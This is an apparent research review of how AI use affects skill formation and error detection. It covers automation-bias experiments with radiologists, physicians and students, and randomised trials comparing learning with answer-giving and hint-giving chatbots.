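*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) extends the question from one career to a whole economy. People in the model are novices in the first period of their lives and experts in the second. An expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them, better than novices could, and the expert hires N − I novices to do the rest. A novice who works beside an expert acquires exactly that expert's skill. There is no other way to acquire it, because the skill is tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down. Novices have no savings and cannot borrow, and wages cannot fall below zero, so all they can offer a good mentor is their labour.

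The economy grows because the best experts each pass their skill on to several novices. In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

(N − I)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when outstanding experts are less rare. In Ide's illustration, N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5, so each working expert hires 1.7 novices on average and output grows by about 30% per generation. Now suppose machines, which are twice as productive as novices, take over another 0.5 of the tasks. Each expert hires 1.2 novices, and growth falls to about 10%. By Ide's formula, output jumps by 68% at first, because machines do the work better and the released novices allow more experts to run projects. Three generations later, output is very slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines, and after four it is 16% lower.

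Every novice in this example still has a job and gets hands-on practice. The harm arises because some move from the best experts to weaker ones, so they learn less and later teach less. The best experts have no reason to prevent this, since novices cannot pay them for the future income that working with them would bring. Total welfare can therefore fall if people give enough weight to future generations' incomes.

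The result reverses if AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more novices overall. With 1.2 novices per project instead of 1.7, an expert would need to run about 42% more projects to teach the same number of people. Ide thinks early data on junior employment fit the pessimistic case better. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) calls the evidence on junior hiring contested, and Ide acknowledges that the data don't show where the affected juniors went.

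Novices may also be able to acquire skill without learning directly from an expert. Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers asked the neonatal nurses about specific incidents, identified the cues they used and helped create a training programme for new nurses. Some of those cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. If AI could draw out and teach tacit knowledge in this way, novices would depend less on having an excellent mentor.

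Firms might instead use experts' knowledge to improve the AI and leave the juniors unskilled. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm in which juniors use AI to do work that once required a senior but don't gain the senior's skill by doing it. If the firm gives juniors a fifth of the work that the AI can't handle and they do it without help, their skill in 2035 is 0.48 on the model's scale instead of 0.39. But this causes a shortfall in quality equal to 4% of the firm's work every year, so a firm that fears losing its juniors to a rival has little reason to do it.

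### What each side expects when the AI is switched off

The case for teaching with AI rests on the same account of learning. If skill grows through attempts and corrections, software that asks a trainee for her diagnosis and then shows her what the patient turned out to have could give her more of both than a busy ward does. Monnerat distinguishes AI that delivers answers from AI that asks questions and gives feedback. Laurah Turner, who oversees AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that she sees deskilling when AI replaces mental effort and "sparks of potential upskilling" when it requires effort.

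Sullivan (2026), in *The real test of an AI tutor*, proposes judging AI tutors by what learners can do without them. Both sides expect trainees to do better while using AI, so neither a high score with it nor a drop without it shows whether AI helped or hindered their learning. Suppose trainees score 90% with AI and 70% without it. If similar trainees who never used AI score 80%, the AI group has learned less. If they score 60%, the AI group has learned more, despite its 20-point drop.

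People who worry about never-skilling expect trainees who learn with AI to perform worse unaided than those who learn without it, at least where the AI provides the answers. They also expect these trainees to miss more errors when they check an AI's work. People who see AI as a teacher expect trainees to perform better unaided if they learn with tools that make them answer first, and the advantage should still be there weeks later if they have really learned something. For experienced professionals, both groups make predictions relative to the professionals' own earlier unaided performance. Those who fear deskilling expect it to fall after a period with AI, particularly on rare cases, while those who see AI as a teacher expect it to hold steady or improve.

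## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

Measuring how many of an AI's errors users catch at work is hard because nobody has a full list of the errors. Many experimenters therefore take cases with known answers, give people advice that is deliberately wrong on some of them, and count how often people follow the wrong advice. Such experiments can test whether people catch fewer errors after a long run of correct output, and whether experienced professionals catch more than beginners.

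### Watching a machine that seldom changes

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied.

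The decline occurred with automation that behaved the same way throughout, even when its reliability was low, so a run of correct output can't be the whole explanation. Regular periods of poor performance seem to have kept the other participants checking. The decline also depended on having other work to do. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability, as the attention account of complacency predicts.

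In their later review of such experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Why people miss rare errors

As AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The experiment did not involve AI, but people who check AI output for mistakes are also looking for something that is usually absent.

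People who seldom find a target give up on each picture sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. In a 2007 follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues traced the misses to the demand for stronger evidence. People could still tell pictures with a target from pictures without one about as well as before, so the misses came from a greater readiness to answer "no" rather than a loss of skill.

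Answering "no" more readily when targets are rare is sensible if a miss is no more harmful than a false alarm. The habit becomes dangerous when a miss is far more harmful, as in cancer screening. When targets are rare, a higher miss rate can still mean fewer misses in total. In 1,000 pictures, missing 7% of 500 tools means 35 misses, while missing 30% of ten tools means three.

Psychologists have disagreed about how much of the effect is due to haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last answer and found that the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that many misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the same key. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder pictures resembling airport baggage scans and found that people missed targets more often when they were rare, even when they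 could correct their answers.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment that compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

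| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but still got over half wrong.

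A correct suggestion can raise a reader's score above what they would get unaided, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The experiment also can't show whether the ten correct suggestions at the start made the radiologists less vigilant, because everyone saw them. Testing that would have required a second group that met an error early on.

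The readers may have responded to the AI much as they would to a colleague. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when unsure.

An AI can also mislead a reader by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten working breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study had few readers, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of examinations with many AI errors.

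### Physicians who had trained in AI use

Language models give reasons for their diagnoses, which might make a wrong diagnosis easier to spot or more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

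About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician. Physicians with access to the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three of six cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases would be about 28 points.

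We can't tell from this trial whether faulty advice made these physicians worse than they would have been alone, because it had no group without AI. The comparison was with physicians who received six good recommendations, so even someone who rejected every bad one would have had less help. Sánchez also points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations did reduce accuracy significantly below the unassisted baseline.

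*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians with AI training and six cases, in which three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models, which hinted at which advice to doubt. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the physicians got both cues together, the trial doesn't show whether an overall accuracy figure alone would have made them check more.

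### Medical students and misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, included a group without AI. They gave 25 multiple-choice exam questions to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI explanations and a third saw plausible but misleading ones. The three groups answered 21%, 23% and 9% of questions correctly, respectively, according to *Study*, a news article on the trial (Solan, 2026).

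Misleading explanations steered students toward particular mistakes. Among students who read them, 70% of the wrong answers were the wrong option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% among students who read no explanation. Students who read any explanation were also more confident. Their average confidence on a three-point scale was 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with misleading ones, compared with 1.42 without explanations. Students who had read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could no longer use doubt to decide which answers to check.

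The size of the effect is harder to interpret. By Solan's figures, students in the misled group chose the promoted wrong option for about 64% of all questions, yet those with correct explanations chose the right option for only 23%. If students believed what they read, correct explanations should have helped far more. One set of explanations may have pointed to an answer more plainly than the other. A score of 21% is also about what guessing would produce on five-option questions, so these students had little knowledge to help them reject a wrong explanation, and their results are a poor guide to how specialists would do.

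Teaching students about AI does not seem to solve this quickly. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites work by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy after training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's limitations before using a chatbot, but did not reliably recognize whether it had helped or harmed them.

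Reports of such experiments sometimes confuse automation bias with deskilling. Redacción Médica's *El riesgo de 'deskilling' médico* (2026), a Spanish news article from September, covers a study of how delegating complex tasks to generative AI makes doctors more vulnerable when the model fails. Its headline presents automation bias among medical residents as a deskilling risk, although a resident who follows a faulty tool may not have lost any skill.

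### How far experience protects

The largest study to compare users by experience involved nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin disease. Xu and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes it. Among laypeople, plain-language explanations from a language model improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but medical students doing the same task deferred noticeably more to its wrong advice.

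The comparison between students and physicians is the more useful one here. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had to list the diseases that might explain an image. Xu thinks that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users can treat it as part of the evidence. Even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

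*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar difference within one specialty, in a smaller experiment that tested 20 radiology residents on 15 written breast-imaging cases. Advanced residents were not swayed when the AI's risk estimate conflicted with the case. The odds ratio of 0.09 for training level implies a very large protective effect, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 20 residents. The residents also read descriptions of images instead of the images themselves, which may have favoured those with more textbook knowledge.

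Even specialists with long experience can accept a wrong AI answer that looks well supported. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer. About one in eight of the AI's answers was wrong, and the researchers had planted none of these errors.

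In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sources may not have caused the switches, though, because physicians already persuaded by the AI might have read its sources more generously. On balance the AI helped, as physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

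The same behaviour can look common or rare depending on the denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that medical experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. By the same measure, the dermatology physicians made harmful changes in 3% of all decisions, yet they abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it. Time pressure did not make the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates seemed to end up further from the truth.

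There is little other evidence on the effect of experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 publications, found three suggesting that vulnerability varies with role or level of experience. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* describes a patient-monitoring experiment in which inaccurate AI predictions worsened people's performance. The experiment included 450 nursing students but only 12 licensed nurses, too few for a useful comparison between the two groups.

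All these comparisons concern experience in the profession rather than experience with the AI, which may have the opposite effect if users become habituated to it. A dermatologist with 20 years of practice may be using a tool for the first time in the experiment, so her resistance to its errors that day doesn't show how she will respond after a year of accepting its answers.

### What happens after people see an error

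The trials with language models were too short to show a habit forming. Physicians saw six cases in the Pakistani trial and 16 questions in Chanda and colleagues' study, while Teng and colleagues' students answered 25 questions. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an older experiment in which researchers varied the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions. The order made no difference to how readily physicians accepted later suggestions.

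A run of good suggestions did not make physicians more accepting, which is evidence against rapid habituation. Bad suggestions did not make them warier either, so there is less reason to expect caution to recover after errors. Jones and colleagues' experiments with a chatbot suggest that people may need to know a suggestion was bad before it can change their behaviour.

In a 2008 laboratory study, *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults, and recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis they looked up. Participants generally looked up too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little. Participants who had seen the software fail during training looked up more, though still not everything, which suggests that direct experience of failure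 increases checking at least for a while.

Search experiments also provide an argument for planting errors in real work. In their 2007 paper, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People remained readier to report a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

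### From the test to the clinic

Most of these experiments included far more AI errors than a professional would meet in practice. The AI's suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the altered recommendations in Pakistan were wrong in half. Frequent errors give doctors more bad advice to follow, so an experiment can exaggerate how often AI misleads them. They probably also put doctors on their guard, so the experiment can exaggerate the share of errors they would catch in practice.

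Participants also know they are in a study, which might make them more careful, or less careful because no patient will suffer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how far a test can differ from ordinary work, although their radiologists were looking for cancers, not AI errors. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal workflow, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a test, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Workload and interruptions may also have differed between the clinic and the test, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

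## Randomised trials of learning with AI

People in those experiments could see the AI's suggestions while they answered, whereas never-skilling concerns what they can do later without the AI. To study it, researchers randomly assign learners to study or practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Random assignment means that a difference in scores can't be due to the kind of person who chooses to use AI.

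### Software developers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. All wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

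The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

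Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The trial is therefore more about people learning something new at any stage of their career than about beginners in a profession.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which tested whether participants could find and explain faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, with a median of three compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who forgets to write "await" before certain functions gets a warning that the function never ran, and has to learn how Trio schedules work to fix it. Most of the AI group had code that worked the first time they ran it, so they had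 less reason to learn this.

Debugging is also the skill developers need to check code written by AI. A developer who lacks it will miss faults even if she reads every line, and may then start reading less, as the paralegal did. However, Shen and Tamkin didn't ask participants to review an AI's work, and they hadn't planned the comparison between types of question.

### Which ways of using the assistant went with better scores

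Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
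| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or confirm the code was right | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Weighted by group size, the average score was about 69% for the 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts, slightly higher than for the developers without AI. The average for the other 12 was about 33%. The people who had the assistant do their checking scored lowest and were the slowest. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

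These groups are very small, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked how Trio works may have been more curious or capable, and might have scored well anyway. The table therefore doesn't show that a developer who delegated everything would have scored 69% if she had asked for explanations.

Some of the AI group noticed that they had learned little. They reported learning less than the other group did, and a few commented that they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston says people in this position are "basically borrowing skills from the AI", which is close to what Ke and colleagues mean by false proficiency.

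The quiz followed within minutes of the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computing students three short C programming exercises to do with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, then tested their recall straight afterwards and again two days later. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it, scoring 41% against 53% on the first test and 39% against 52% on the second. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group seems to have taken in less during the exercises. But many of the questions were about details of the program the student had just submitted, and forgetting those is less serious than being unable to write another program.

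### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that hints

The developers chose whether to ask for answers or explanations. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) made that choice for their participants by testing two versions of a chatbot. The trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 and was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

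Some classes practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem on request. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to withhold the answer and offer hints that teachers had designed. The rest practised without AI. All the classes then sat an exam without AI.

| | Grades in practice, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
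|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's guardrails only prevented the harm, though people often cite the trial as evidence that guardrails solve the problem. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that GPT Tutor users did no better in the exam than students who had practised on their own, although their practice grades were more than twice as high. This is reassuring for someone worried about never-skilling, but gives less support to the view that AI tutors teach better than ordinary practice.

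Much briefer help can also lower unaided scores. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults recruited online solved fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the solutions. After about ten minutes the assistant became unavailable without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. In the larger of the two fraction experiments, which analysed 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of these problems and the others solved 77%. The smaller experiment found a wider gap, but it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by using the AI.

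Most adults learned fractions at school, so this experiment is probably better evidence about effort than about learning a new skill. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and in the smaller experiment the AI group skipped more of the final ones (20% against 11%). In the larger experiment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also asked how people had used the assistant. Those who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final fraction problems, while those who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. This difference may not be due to the hints. People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%, far more than the group that never had it, although both had practised unaided. Those who ignored it were therefore probably more able or more motivated from the start, and the same may be true of those who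 asked for hints.

Random assignment avoids this problem. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool. They compared the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the middle of a group to above about 58% of it.

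Steering learners towards using AI to help them think, instead of having it do the work, raised later test scores in four of the six trials. The gains were 0.18 SD for GPT Tutor over GPT Base, 0.22 SD for written guidance on how to use the AI, 0.13 to 0.14 SD for a requirement to take notes, and 0.78 SD for a structured sequence of prompts in a small engineering trial. In the other two, students learned no more from a programming tutor that guided them than from plain ChatGPT, and Esperanto students who received advice on using ChatGPT pasted in fewer questions but scored no higher.

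### Trials in which AI improved unaided results

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial, in which students learned more with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Proctors and surveys detected more rule-breaking in the AI group on this test, which might account for about a fifth of the gain. On a second test a week later, with no sign of cheating, the AI group scored 3.9 points higher, a difference slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual standard.

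Most of these students used the AI to explain things. Only 9% of the AI users had it do the work without also using it to learn. Graders rated this group's essays highly in the first session, but a week later, when the students had to write alone, their essays were no better than anyone else's.

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other trials that compared students who had AI with students who didn't, and also found an average gain, of 0.19 SD on unaided tests (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The 14 include the trial in Turkey, whose 17% loss equals 0.19 SD, or about five marks out of 100, and is one of the worst results in the set. The average covers only students, so it excludes Shen and Tamkin's developers and the adults who solved fractions.

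Two of the larger gains came from schools where teachers used AI in their lessons. In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes either carried on as usual or spent half their lessons for eight weeks using Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot. Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a final test taken without AI. In Nigeria, secondary students who practised English with a chatbot in teacher-led sessions gained 0.24 SD and also did better in their school's regular English exam. These sessions took place after school, so some of the gain may be due to the teachers and the extra attention.

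A trial with 334 university students in Berlin found no sign that delaying AI help improved learning, although the theory of learning through effort suggests that students should do better if they try first and get help later. Students who could consult an AI tutor at any time while reading an economics textbook scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than students with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored only 0.13 SD higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that may be due to chance. Perhaps the ten minutes of reading didn't make them attempt anything difficult, or perhaps they needed the explanations earlier.

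Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 law students brought together a set of legal sources, with or without AI, and then applied them to a client's problem without AI. The students who had used AI for the first task did better on both. But because the second task used the same sources, they may have understood those sources better without having become better at legal analysis. A task with new sources would have been a stronger test. In the last stage, all the students revised their memos with AI, and some of those with the best drafts made them worse.

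Qualified professionals can also learn from AI, though the less experienced among them may not. Autor registered a trial (*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*) of a specialised AI tool that drafts and critiques patent claims, with lawyers at several levels of experience. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better afterwards without it, but junior lawyers did not. The senior lawyers may have known enough to see why the AI's wording was better than theirs.

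### Medical and dental students

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, compares two studies of medical students with seemingly conflicting results. Teng and colleagues found that misleading AI explanations made students less accurate and correct ones didn't help. Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior students through 12 months of hospital rotations in which the students used AI for diagnosis under senior doctors' supervision. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported knowing more about AI, and those who reported knowing more tended to score higher for critical thinking. Ong, Sui and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain the difference between the two studies.

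Neither study measured what students had learned to do alone. In Teng and colleagues' study, students could see the explanations while they answered. Xin and colleagues relied on students' self-ratings and did not assign students at random, so keen students may have both used the AI more and rated their own thinking more highly.

Four trials that Contractor and Reyes reviewed did test medical or dental students without AI:

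- After a week of revising orthopaedics, 110 medical students in China took a long exam. Those who had revised with ChatGPT scored 0.40 SD higher than those who had used ordinary internet sources.
- In Cyprus, 70 dental students sat a surprise test after an assignment on radiation biology, and those who had used ChatGPT scored 0.52 SD higher.
- A group of 187 dental students in Wuhan spent a week learning operative skills from videos. Those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 SD higher in a virtual-reality test.
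- Among 77 interns on a paediatric heart ward in Guangzhou, two weeks of teaching with ChatGPT made no difference, but nearly everyone scored close to full marks, so the exam could hardly have detected one.

AI also seems good at teaching manual skills. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* combines 12 randomised trials of training in clinical simulations, many of which used AI to monitor trainees' performance and give feedback. For surgery and other invasive procedures, trainees learned more with AI than with traditional teaching. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while the system showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than a comparison group in three sessions without the guidance, so their advantage did not depend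 on seeing the path.

For assessment and diagnosis, however, the 12 trials showed no significant difference between AI and traditional teaching. The emergency physician needs these skills to decide whether to believe a tool that suggests pneumonia. The gains in medicine are mostly in factual knowledge and manual skill, and they may not extend to clinical judgement.

### Time saved and time spent

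Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and most students used all of it. Outside a laboratory, a student can use AI to finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding from their trial that widespread AI use will increase learning.

In a study of Chinese secondary students, the AI users whose exam results suffered were mainly those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored just as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines a commercial mathematics platform over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but it covers a far longer period.

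Making AI slightly harder to use may help people learn. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants had to give up a randomly assigned part of their reward for each hint or answer they requested. Between the first and last rounds, scores rose by 1.95 points for people without AI, 1.66 for those who gave up more per request and 1.32 for those who gave up less. This order would be expected if easy help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak because even the largest difference, between people without AI and those who gave up less, could well be due to chance.

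### What the AI did, who learned and when the test came

The table sets some of the trials side by side. All the results are from tests without AI, compared with learners who had none.

| Trial | Learners | What the AI did | When the test came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Software developers | Wrote or explained code on request | Minutes later | Lower |
| Bergh and Vassar | First-year computing students | Wrote or explained code on request | Minutes and two days later | Lower both times |
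| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | High-school students | Gave answers | After the practice sessions | Lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | High-school students | Gave hints | After the practice sessions | About the same |
| Liu and colleagues | Adults recruited online | Gave answers or hints on request | Immediately | Lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Explained or drafted on request | Minutes and a week later | Higher, then a smaller lead |
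| Gemini in Sierra Leone | Schoolchildren | Guided them through lessons | End of eight weeks | Higher |

Learners did worst where the AI would complete the exercise for them and they were then tested on a similar task. Contractor and Reyes' students also had a chatbot that would do the work, but they were tested on facts and concepts, which a person can pick up from a good explanation. Learning to find a bug or solve an equation is harder to do by reading how someone else did it. This can't be the whole explanation, since German university students who practised Python with ChatGPT did no worse on an unaided coding test than those who practised without it, and possibly better.

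Feedback is harder to assess because it takes many forms. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Physics students in a Chinese high school received AI feedback on five weeks of homework but gained little or nothing in their end-of-term exam. The people practising empathy had to produce every response themselves, but the same overview notes that these trials assign people to a tool, not to a way of thinking, so they can't prove that mental effort explains why one tool teaches better than another.

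Few trials had a long enough delay before testing to distinguish learning from short-term memory. The longest was in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* Akgun and Toker (2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks after the students had attempted problems with AI support and then been taught the material. Retention depended on how the students' later practice was organised. But every student had begun with the AI, so the study compares ways of practising with it and doesn't show how they would have done without it. *From generative-AI feedback to sport skill learning* reports that university students who had received AI feedback on a sports skill were still ahead 14 days after the feedback stopped, but cautions that two weeks is too short to establish lasting learning.

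Only one of these studies tested something close to checking. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research by Rani and colleagues in which, over four weeks, people judged whether claims were true. Talking to an AI improved their judgements while it was available, but their accuracy on new claims without it fell over the month. The study had no group without AI, so the decline may have had another cause, such as boredom or harder claims.

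### From an hour of practice to years of training

Junior doctors and developers learn over years, from colleagues as well as software, and their careers depend on what they learn. The developers who learned Trio for a flat fee had no such incentive to remember it. A small loss of learning in each session could add up over years of training. It could also disappear as trainees run into problems the AI can't solve, or learn from experience when to ask for an explanation.

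The tools have also changed since Shen and Tamkin's trial. The assistant in that trial responded only to questions in a chat window, and even its heaviest users had to decide what to ask. AI agents now often complete whole programming tasks on their own. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with agents, but nobody has yet tested this in a comparable trial.

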